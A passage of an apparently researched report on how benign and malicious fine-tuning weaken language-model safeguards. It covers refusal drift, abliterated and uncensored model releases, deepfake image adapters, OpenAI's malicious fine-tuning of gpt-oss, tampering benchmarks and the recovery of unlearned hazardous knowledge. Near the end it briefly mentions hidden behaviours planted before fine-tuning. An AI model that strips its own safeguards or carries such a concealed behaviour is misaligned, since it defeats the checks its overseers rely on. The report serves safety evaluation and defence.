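Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, both on answers it should flag and on answers it shouldn't. If fine-tuning raises the true rate from 5% to 15%, the flagged rate rises from 14% to 22%. Both figures are too high, but the measured rise is 8 points instead of 10. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which an imperfect judge inflates low rates and deflates high ones. So even when the judge's error rates are the same before and after fine-tuning, the measurements tend to understate the change.

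If fine-tuning leaves the true rate at 5% but makes answers blunter, and the judge then passes only 80% of the harmless ones, the flagged rate rises from 14% to 23.5% although the model is no more harmful. The tester could correct for the judge's errors, but only after measuring its error rates separately for each model. Fiedler compared two models on exam questions and corrected both with error rates measured on one of them. In one subject, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

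Rewriting the judge's instructions may not be enough to fix such errors. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed a verdict when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as unsafe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. If medicine is similar, a judge could miss the dosing errors that matter most to the hospital.

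In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) compared the drift measured by an automated judge with the drift people found. They used LoRA to train Tiny Aya Global, a model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, and repeated the training with three seeds. The judge, Qwen3Guard, graded answers to 291 harmful requests in each language. The share it flagged in Korean rose from 5.2% to an average of 17.9%, with no detected change in English. Removing the Korean training data did not detectably change the rise.

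Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read a selection of the answers from one seed without knowing which model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the judge's 14.1 for that seed. Nikkumbh and colleagues conclude that the drift is real but that the judge overstates it, since the readers confirmed about 40% to 75% of the rise the judge measured. A member of the team had also read answers in two smaller samples and detected no significant rise.

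After adaptation, the judge also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the model's Korean answers to harmless questions. If that increase comes only from the judge reacting to the model's new style, subtracting it reduces the average rise on harmful requests from 12.7 points to 7.2. This correction is rough, because the harmless questions were written to sound alarming and nobody read the answers to them.

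On a second model, Granite 4.1, the judge's figure rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, but only two of four human readers found any rise. Nikkumbh and colleagues call that drift likely but not established.

### Drift or general damage

Fine-tuning also made Tiny Aya slightly worse at following ordinary instructions. Its average score fell from 6.32 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale. The weaker refusals could therefore be a symptom of general damage to the model. To test this, Nikkumbh and colleagues scaled down the trained LoRA update without retraining. They also replaced it with two random updates that were just as large in every part of the model. The table shows the results for one seed.

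| Update applied to the base model | Change in flagged Korean answers (points) | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the trained update | +3.8 | −0.08 |
| Half | +5.5 | −0.24 |
| Three quarters | +9.3 | −0.32 |
| Full | +14.1 | −0.38 |
| First random update | +0.3 | +0.02 |
| Second random update | −0.3 | +0.04 |

Neither random update produced a detectable rise, so the size of the weight change can't explain the drift. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' calculation that a step in a random direction should do almost no harm. But the random updates didn't lower the task score either, so they don't show what an equally damaging update would do to refusals.

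The quarter-strength update is a better test of that. Over three seeds, it raised the flagged rate by 4.0 points with no detected fall in the task score. Subtracting the judge's change on harmless questions reduces the rise to 3.2 points. The result is borderline because the interval, from −0.2 to 6.9, just includes zero.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model to summarise news. Its summaries improved, but the share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that the judge flagged rose by 4.5 points. The share flagged among its answers to harmless requests did not rise on average. The general task score still fell, so general damage may partly explain the increase in flagged answers. The cause matters less to a supplier, because its product would have become less safe while improving at its intended job.

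### What a single test can establish

Many of the small differences could easily be due to chance, such as a 5-point change measured with one training run and a few hundred prompts, or the ranking of two models that score a few points apart.

Refusals fell in 15 of SafeTune's 16 models. Chance is a poor explanation for this, because it should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. A biased judge could produce errors in one direction, but the outside readers confirmed a rise in harmful answers for Tiny Aya without using the judge's verdicts.

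The same uncertainty makes good scores less reassuring. A model that refuses all 100 test requests could comply with up to 3.7% of similar ones, according to the Wilson interval. Testers who ask each question once can also miss a weakness that persistent users would find. If a model complies with a request on 10% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see a refusal, but a user who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting an answer.

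Variation between seeds matters differently to the hospital than to a researcher because the hospital uses one finished model, whose safety depends partly on the seed that produced it. Testing the chat model can't show which seed the supplier will get, and testing one note-writer reveals little about the next. If the supplier retrains every month, even with the same settings, it needs to test every new version.

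## Studies of adapted models that people have published

Researchers who run controlled experiments choose the training data and settings themselves. They often choose Alpaca or Dolly because other researchers have used them, but a hospital supplier would probably use neither. Some researchers have therefore tested models that people had already adapted for their own purposes and published, mostly on Hugging Face. These models come from real data and training decisions, although the researchers often don't know what those were.

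### One hundred models

In April 2026, Khan, Winecoff, Bogen and Hadfield-Menell published *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, an analysis of 100 models. These included widely deployed models that others had fine-tuned for medicine and law, and controlled adaptations of open models, which the researchers tested alongside their base models.

Published models and controlled adaptations make up for each other's weaknesses. A published legal model reflects what a developer actually did, but its scores could differ from those of its supposed base model for several reasons. With a controlled adaptation, the starting point and recipe are known, but the result may not resemble any model in use.

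The researchers used general safety benchmarks and benchmarks specific to a field. A general benchmark might include requests for help with a weapon, while a medical one might test whether the model goes along with a patient who wants to stop taking insulin. After benign fine-tuning, the scores changed a lot, and models often improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others.

Opposite changes like these can be real. Suppose a legal assistant learns to refuse more questions about weapons and fewer about hiding assets from a court. Its general score would rise and its legal score would fall, and both would be accurate. But noise can also cause opposite changes. If fine-tuning had no effect, chance alone would move two scores in opposite directions about half the time, so small contradictions between benchmarks are weak evidence of a real change. Khan and colleagues describe the changes they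 found as large, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though some of them could still come from an automated judge whose scores are affected by a model's new style.

Varied changes across many models are the kind of evidence required to support the prediction claim, although a wide gap between two base models can remain after fine-tuning. Khan and colleagues conclude that developers need to re-evaluate fine-tuned models in settings close to the intended use, and that governance centred on base-model evaluations misses practical sources of harm. Their results are also evidence against relying on any single test of the adapted model, because a supplier that ran only a general benchmark could see its product's score improve while the product became more dangerous to patients.

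### Published medical models

In the study of robotic health attendants, UltraMedical became safer after medical fine-tuning, while three other model families became less safe. In Google's MedGemma, the effect depended on model size. Across all the pairs, medical fine-tuning had no significant overall safety benefit, and someone who read only that result might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning makes little difference.

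*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* suggests that the losses come from training medical models to do well on clinical questions, which rewards following instructions and may make the models less likely to refuse them. UltraMedical's improvement suggests that medical training can preserve safety if developers design it to. Both ideas are plausible, but comparing published models can't confirm them, because the models differ in their data, training methods and base models.

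Earlier comparisons were smaller. In 2024, Cisco's *Fine-tuning LLMs breaks their safety and security alignment* compared Llama-2-7B with three published versions fine-tuned for biomedicine, finance and law. The researchers found the fine-tuned versions more than three times as susceptible to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Three versions of one model are too few to show how common such changes are. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, also from 2024, reported that a small amount of LoRA training on harmless data significantly changed how much toxic text Gemma, Llama and Phi models produced. It also examined versions made by members of the public.

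### A census of small models

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, took a more systematic approach to choosing models. They work at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology and wanted a varied set of published models on which to test a repair method. They selected the models as follows:

1. They listed text-generating models on Hugging Face that had one to two billion weights and dated from after September 2024, and ranked them by how many derivatives each had.
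2. They picked four widely adapted models, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen families. Together these had about 2,700 derivatives that carried a tag naming the original.
3. They filtered the derivatives by keyword, which left about 1,300.
4. A language model read each derivative's description and answered four yes-or-no questions, on whether it documented the task, the training method, the dataset and safety.
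5. The researchers read the descriptions with the highest scores and chose a varied set by hand, typically three or four derivatives for each original.

Han and Takahashi kept two families for the main tests and compared 12 models with two base models. The 12 are less than half a percent of the tagged derivatives and are not a random sample. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that their method favours well-documented models. These may also have been trained more carefully, which would make the average loss look too small. The sample also deliberately includes models that someone had made unsafe, which would make the loss look too large. The average therefore can't be generalised to Hugging Face as a whole.

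The researchers used 15 public benchmarks to score four things: how safely a model handles harmful requests, how safely it handles requests for help with cyberattacks, how readily it answers harmless requests, and its general ability. The table shows how the scores in the Llama family differ from those of the base model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A minus sign always means a worse result.

| Model | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability |
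|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (pre-trained checkpoint) | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |

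Han and Takahashi report average losses of 4.9 points on harmful requests and 4.8 on cyber misuse. They included the pre-trained checkpoint, which had no safety training to lose, to see whether their repair would help it too. Without that checkpoint, the average losses are 3.1 and 0.6 points. Aegis-SFT-DPO accounts for most of the remaining loss, and with both excluded, the average cyber-misuse score improves by 4.3 points.

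Six of the seven derivatives handled harmful requests less safely than the base model. Seth and colleagues found a similar pattern in controlled experiments, where 15 of 16 models refused less. But four of the seven derivatives handled cyber misuse more safely, including three that had got worse on harmful requests. All seven lost general ability, so part of the change may be ordinary damage from training.

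The Qwen family's average loss was larger, but it came mainly from refusing harmless requests, and the average score on harmful requests did not fall. A buyer who had studied only the Llama models would have expected a different problem.

The Abliterated model shows why a model's label is a poor substitute for testing it. Its maker tried to remove its refusals, yet it lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests. The removal may have worked badly, or the small base model may already have complied with many of these requests.

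Han and Takahashi's repair provides some evidence that derivatives remain internally similar to their base model. They found a direction in the base model's internal activity associated with safe answers, turned it into a rank-1 adapter and added that adapter to each derivative without further training. In the Llama family, this raised the average score on harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than the derivatives had lost. It also improved safety in the Qwen family, but it harmed general ability and the handling of harmless requests more than in the Llama family.

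### Why the cause is hard to establish

Someone who adapts "Llama" may start from the pre-trained checkpoint in the table or from the chat model, and a published model's name and description don't always show which one the developer used. If a researcher compares a model adapted from the checkpoint with the chat model, fine-tuning will appear to have removed refusals that the checkpoint never had.

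Even when a tester compares an adapted model with the right base model, the difference reflects everything the developer did. A published medical model, for example, may have gone through continued pre-training, instruction training and a merge with another model. The tester can't tell from the comparison which step caused a change, or whether a different learning rate would have avoided it. Controlled experiments can answer those questions by changing one thing at a time.

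Developers are also more likely to publish models that work, and a company that sells its model may never publish it. The hospital supplier has good reason to keep its note-writer private because the training data contain patients' records. Studies of public models would miss it and any other adapted model that a company keeps on its own servers.

### Language models with their refusals removed

Some people deliberately remove a model's refusals. One popular method, abliteration, requires no training. It builds on a 2024 paper in which Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Abliteration edits the weights to disable that part. In May, the US public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but had recently become far easier and more popular.

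*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Heretic is a tool that removes refusals.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether such models behave as labelled. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words associated with removing safeguards and found 8,608 repositories, the folders in which people publish models. He then sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as models with 70 billion.

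GPT-5 judged whether each answer complied, and its verdicts matched the author's in 99.7% of a sample of 300. Nonsensical answers counted as non-compliance, so a broken model would not be counted as uncensored. The two percentages are averages for two groups of models, which is weaker evidence than comparing each modified model with its own base model. But a gap of 61 points is hard to explain by the choice of models alone.

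For these models, the base model's refusal rate is almost irrelevant, but tests of its abilities are still useful because abliteration is meant to leave those abilities intact. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found in September 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known flaws in web browsers in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards. The first result alone would have been enough to estimate much of what an uncensored version could do.

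The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. By the end of that month, a start-up called Abliteration was offering a version without the built-in refusals, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Abliteration markets it for offensive cybersecurity, testing AI agents and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The company says the model keeps GLM-5.3's reasoning and programming skills, and that its models won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that a US company was commercialising dangerous functions without any oversight.

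Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine", and security researchers do need answers that models with safeguards refuse to give. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed was still different, while Arditi said he felt torn.

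Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but an uncensored model may not have been designed for either. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber use. Others with similar marketing remained, and Hugging Face did not explain why it treated them differently.

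### Image adapters that depict real people

Deliberate misuse of adapters is easier to see with image models, because adapter makers often name an adapter after the person it depicts. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai for adapted text-to-image models intended to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. They mainly studied versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two open model families.

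"Deepfakes on Demand" found almost 35,000 downloadable models adapted to produce deepfakes of real people. Nearly all were on Civitai, and they were downloaded about 15 million times between November 2022 and early 2025. Of 2,000 models analyzed in detail, 96% targeted women, and nothing suggested that the women had consented. Tags and descriptions indicated that many models were meant for making sexual images, a use the hosting sites' rules prohibited. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

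Most of the models were LoRA adapters. Making one could take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer, so the difficulty of training no longer protects people who aren't famous. The number of new adapters grew faster after Flux came out in August 2024.

These adapters show a limit of base-model testing that has little to do with refusals. An image model has probably never learned the face of someone with a few thousand followers, so a tester who asked the base model for a picture of that person would get a stranger and might conclude that the model can't produce the deepfake. The adapter adds the person's likeness to a model that can already put a realistic person in any scene. An upstream developer couldn't find this danger by testing the released model alone, but could find it by also training and testing such an adapter of a consenting volunteer.

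The researchers did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons. They judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description, so they can't say how convincing the models' pictures are. They also counted only public models, which leaves out those shared in private groups.

The problem has continued. Transformer, the publication Stokel-Walker wrote for, reported in June 2026 that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of senior US political figures.

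Other people have adapted image models to produce child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic material of this kind. They cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet.

### Finding and counting the derivatives

Counts of adapted models depend on how researchers search, so the difference between the 8,608 repositories that Sokhansanj found in September 2025 and the 6,500 models reported for July 2026 doesn't indicate a decline. He searched for many more words, including "roleplay", which would also pick up models that nobody had made for harmful purposes. He also counted repositories rather than models, and one modified model can appear in several repositories in different file formats. More than half of the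 models he identified used the GGUF format, which suits home computers.

A keyword search also misses any model whose maker gave it a name that doesn't reveal the modification. Sokhansanj notes that it can be hard to tell which original model was adapted, and that some makers conceal this. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes finding these models at scale as the biggest barrier to studying them. Testing a single suspect model is fairly simple by comparison, since anyone can send it harmful requests and read the answers.

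Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, in several countries, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a harm. If someone merges two adapters into a chat model, compresses the result and uploads it under a new name, the new file need not include the names of any earlier authors. The hospital supplier could download that file in good faith and look up the safety tests for the wrong base model.

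The repositories that Sokhansanj found had 43.1 million recorded downloads, which is not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models uploaded by five accounts made up 60.6% of the 43.1 million, and models uploaded by 20 accounts made up 85.8%. A platform that wanted to restrict these models could therefore affect most downloads by acting against a few accounts, at least until other people uploaded copies.

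But download counts don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face doesn't publish figures per person, and one company that starts a new cloud server every morning may download the same model hundreds of times. Someone else may download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers, whose use would not appear in the count. Download counts were missing for 837 of the repositories.

Connecting a published model to a person it has harmed is even harder. A company that offers a model through its own service can keep records and look for misuse, but nobody keeps central records of how models are used on private computers. If a patient received a dangerous answer from an adapted model, or a woman found fake pictures of herself online, an investigator would first have to work out which of thousands of model files had produced the answer or the pictures.

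## Attempts to test or forecast downstream change in advance

Before release, an upstream developer can fine-tune its own model to be as dangerous as possible, as a substitute for testing the thousands of adapted models that don't exist yet. If the result is still tolerable, the developer has some reason to expect that other people's versions will be too. This is the best reply to the claim that upstream testing can't establish downstream risk, because it doesn't assume that the base model's refusals will survive fine-tuning. Other researchers have tried to keep good test results valid through more fine-tuning, or to forecast how a particular dataset will change a model before anyone trains on it.

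### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, a team at the company tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that other developers had estimated the harm from open-weight models by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which does not measure what attackers could do by changing the weights.

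The team assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then continued the model's reinforcement learning. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without reducing its general ability. Further training targeted biological weapons and hacking. The team left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI's safety policy tracks, because the model was far from a worrying level and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

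For biology, the team used public and private collections of questions to train gpt-oss to search the web as it reasoned. In early tests, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, so the team had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into instructions from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its policy, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was probably below that level too.

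| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how (multiple choice) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished experiments | Worse | Significantly better |

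The fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average across four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

For hacking, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges kept out of training, the model's score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated attacks on a computer network without hints. Three other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

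Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not advance them substantially. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### Where the extra danger came from

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browsing tool. Neither helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

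An ordinary test of the base model would therefore have given almost the same result on hacking as the expensive one. In biology, it could have badly underestimated the model's capabilities. The released model scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Upstream developers can learn a lot about misuse from capability tests, as long as they first remove the refusals that hide the model's capabilities. An attacker also may not need a million dollars, because someone who downloads a version with its refusals removed and connects it to a search tool may already have most of the gain.

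The team did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way as gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's relative danger. This makes the conclusion that it added little risk a cautious one. But even a small addition can leave the total risk too high. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

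They also list reasons why their attack may have been too weak. The training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools were basic. The team did not continue pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which might have helped more than reinforcement learning. They published only an outline of the method and kept the fine-tuned weights private. This is sensible because both could help an attacker, but outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough the attack was.

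The idea has since appeared in at least one published framework, by Tse and colleagues, but that doesn't show how many developers act on it. Past practice gives some reason to doubt that many do. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no such attacks.

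### Whether fine-tuning sets a ceiling for other attacks

Che and colleagues test language models on the principle engineers often use when they load a structure more heavily than it should ever have to bear. Changing a model's weights is a more powerful intervention than prompting it, so a model that withstands fine-tuning should also withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

To test this, they applied eight methods of "unlearning" to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They then tested each model against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with its weights or internal activity.

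The table shows the accuracy of the best version from each of four methods on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Each question has four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
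| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting left the knowledge in the model, although testing with only questions or prompt attacks would have suggested that nearly all of it was gone. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR was much more resistant, but the TAR model's writing was often not fluent, so few people would want to use it.

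The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The researchers then tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which only the team members connected with the institute had seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

Fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can do, but not a guaranteed upper limit, since one unfamiliar attack exceeded it on five models. All 65 models came from the same original, and most were successive versions from the same training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent cases. On the original model, which had nothing to recover, the best prompt attack did slightly better than tampering.

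This experiment also leaves open whether the results of one team's fine-tuning put an upper limit on what another team's could achieve, which matters more for open-weight models. Che and colleagues found, encouragingly, that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, so many attacks probably exploit related weaknesses and a tester may not need all of them. But the harmful fine-tuning attacks behaved differently from the rest, and even from one another, so a tester can't safely assume that results from one will predict results from the others.

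### Twenty-one models under the same tests

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights against nine kinds of modification, running 40 search trials for each combination to find the most damaging settings. An automated judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing.

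They counted a modified model only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on a capability test, because a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge is of little use to an attacker. Without this limit, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the capability test, down from 59%.

Even with the limit, the worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for every model. Smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave scores of up to 0.88 and 0.93. Several models had been trained to resist tampering, but this mostly failed to protect them. Another TAR model lowered the worst case most, by 0.12, but its capability score was only about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version.

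Safety training had no consistent effect on how harmful models were after malicious modification. In the Qwen3 family, chat models generally ended up less harmful than the pre-trained checkpoints. At four billion parameters, the average score across the malicious modifications was 0.76 for the chat model and 0.84 for the checkpoint. In the Llama 3 family, chat models usually ended up more harmful, but the difference was very small except at one billion parameters. Both kinds of Llama model had similar refusal rates after tampering, but the chat models gave better answers, apparently because training a model to be helpful can also make it more helpful to an attacker.

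The worst cases were too similar to help a buyer much in choosing between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a harmfulness score of 0.64 before modification and 0.90 in the worst case. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from a family with substantial safety training, reached 0.88. These results are consistent with the view of Casper and colleagues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only increase the effort required.

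### The logic of a worst-case test

M again stands for the base model and *a* for one way of adapting it. If R(*a*(M)) is the measured danger of the adapted model, then

highest R(*a*(M)) found in testing ≤ highest R(*a*(M)) possible

because the tests cover only some of the possible adaptations. The worst result found is therefore a lower bound on the worst possible result. It becomes an upper bound only with a further assumption, that nobody else will find anything worse.

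A simple calculation shows how much a search can miss. Suppose a tester tries n settings at random, and a share q of all settings is worse than some level. The chance of missing all of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 40 settings are drawn at random, the chance of missing the worst 7% is 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5%. The chance of missing the worst 1% is 67%. Hossain and colleagues used a guided search, which should do better than random draws. But any search is limited to the datasets and training methods the tester included, and an attacker needs only one setting that works.

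The assumption also weakens with time. OpenAI measured what its team could achieve with the data and tools of 2025, but people who downloaded gpt-oss can keep it indefinitely, and can later connect it to better software or train it on examples written by a stronger model. Comparisons with rival models also go out of date, so a finding of little added risk applies only to the date of the comparison. In the 2025 study, every model failed the simulated network attacks without hints, but a year later the open-weight GLM-5.3 could write some working browser exploits. GLM-5.3 is a different model, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss.

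Worst-case testing is still useful, because a bad result proves that at least one dangerous adaptation exists. The strength of a good result depends on how hard developers tried to find such an adaptation, which is a reason for them to publish their budgets, the kinds of data they used and how many approaches they tried. If outside teams with comparable resources then tried and failed to exceed the reported worst case, the result would deserve more confidence.

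Worst-case tests are also better suited to deliberate misuse than to accidental drift, which is the hospital supplier's concern with its note-writer. From a report that an attacker could raise the chat model's harmfulness score to 0.88, the supplier can't tell whether training on clinical notes will raise it to 0.1 or 0.5, or whether the product will start inventing doses. In principle, a true ceiling would cover the note-writer too, but a ceiling close to the top of the scale rules out almost no outcomes.

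Upstream developers could better approximate the supplier's situation by running a set of harmless fine-tuning jobs. Two of the nine modifications in TamperBench used harmless data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored an average of 0.35 after these and 0.85 after the malicious ones. With one of the protective training methods, it scored 0.26 after the harmless modifications and still 0.85 after the malicious ones. That protection might have helped a well-meaning supplier, but a buyer who looked only at the worst case would have thought it useless.

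*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can plant hidden behaviours in a model before fine-tuning begins. In a variation on this, a developer could also build a model to behave well until someone fine-tunes it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

In the experiments by Che and colleagues, unlearned models scored close to chance before an attack and recovered most of their knowledge within 16 steps of fine-tuning. A model that had never learned the material might also score close to chance, but it would have nothing to recover. A short fine-tuning run can often distinguish between these two cases when a low score on the base model can't.

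O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce a model that had never learned the material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each, and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. Their more selective filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for words from a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
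2. A small language model read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to contain hazardous material.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8 to 9% of the data. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

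They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of material that had been filtered out, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models resisted substantially, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best existing protections added after pre-training. Harmless fine-tuning is the more relevant test for ordinary suppliers. Training on Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly disabled "circuit breaking", a protection added after pre-training.

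This is the best evidence that some upstream results can survive adaptation. If a developer shows that a filtered model lacks a certain kind of knowledge, a supplier that fine-tunes it on clinical notes has little reason to expect that knowledge to appear.

This result has limits. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, far less than the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker. The models were small, and the researchers stopped training the unfiltered one when it reached 50% on the main test of hazardous biology. The questions measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to make one. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. Circuit breaking did prevent this in the filtered models, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents.

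Filtering appeared less effective in gpt-oss, for which OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in pre-training. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biological knowledge between gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can still learn a fact when half the documents containing it are removed, but not when all of them are. Casper and colleagues also think the effect of filtering may depend on how developers do it.

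They also conclude from existing studies that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Filtering is therefore of limited use against the kinds of drift that concern the hospital. A medical product needs information about drug doses, and no filter can remove its ability to state a wrong dose.

### Forecasts from the training data

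Another approach tries to predict the effects of training from the supplier's data. The gradient ranking by He and colleagues was an early attempt, but it proved unreliable outside its original setting. Newer methods use the model's internal activity. *DataShield* (2026) introduced one that, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains, finds a direction in that activity that separates compliant answers from refusals, then ranks training examples by how far they shift the model along it. *DataShield* tested the method by fine-tuning models separately on the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. The method identified damaging examples better than rival methods in most tests. But a ranking only shows which examples are worse than others, and a supplier that wants to know how far its refusal rate will fall needs a forecast in percentage points.

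In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) looked for a warning sign in the relationship between the data used to teach a model to refuse and the data a customer wants to fine-tune it on. They suspected that refusals would be more fragile when the two datasets were similar.

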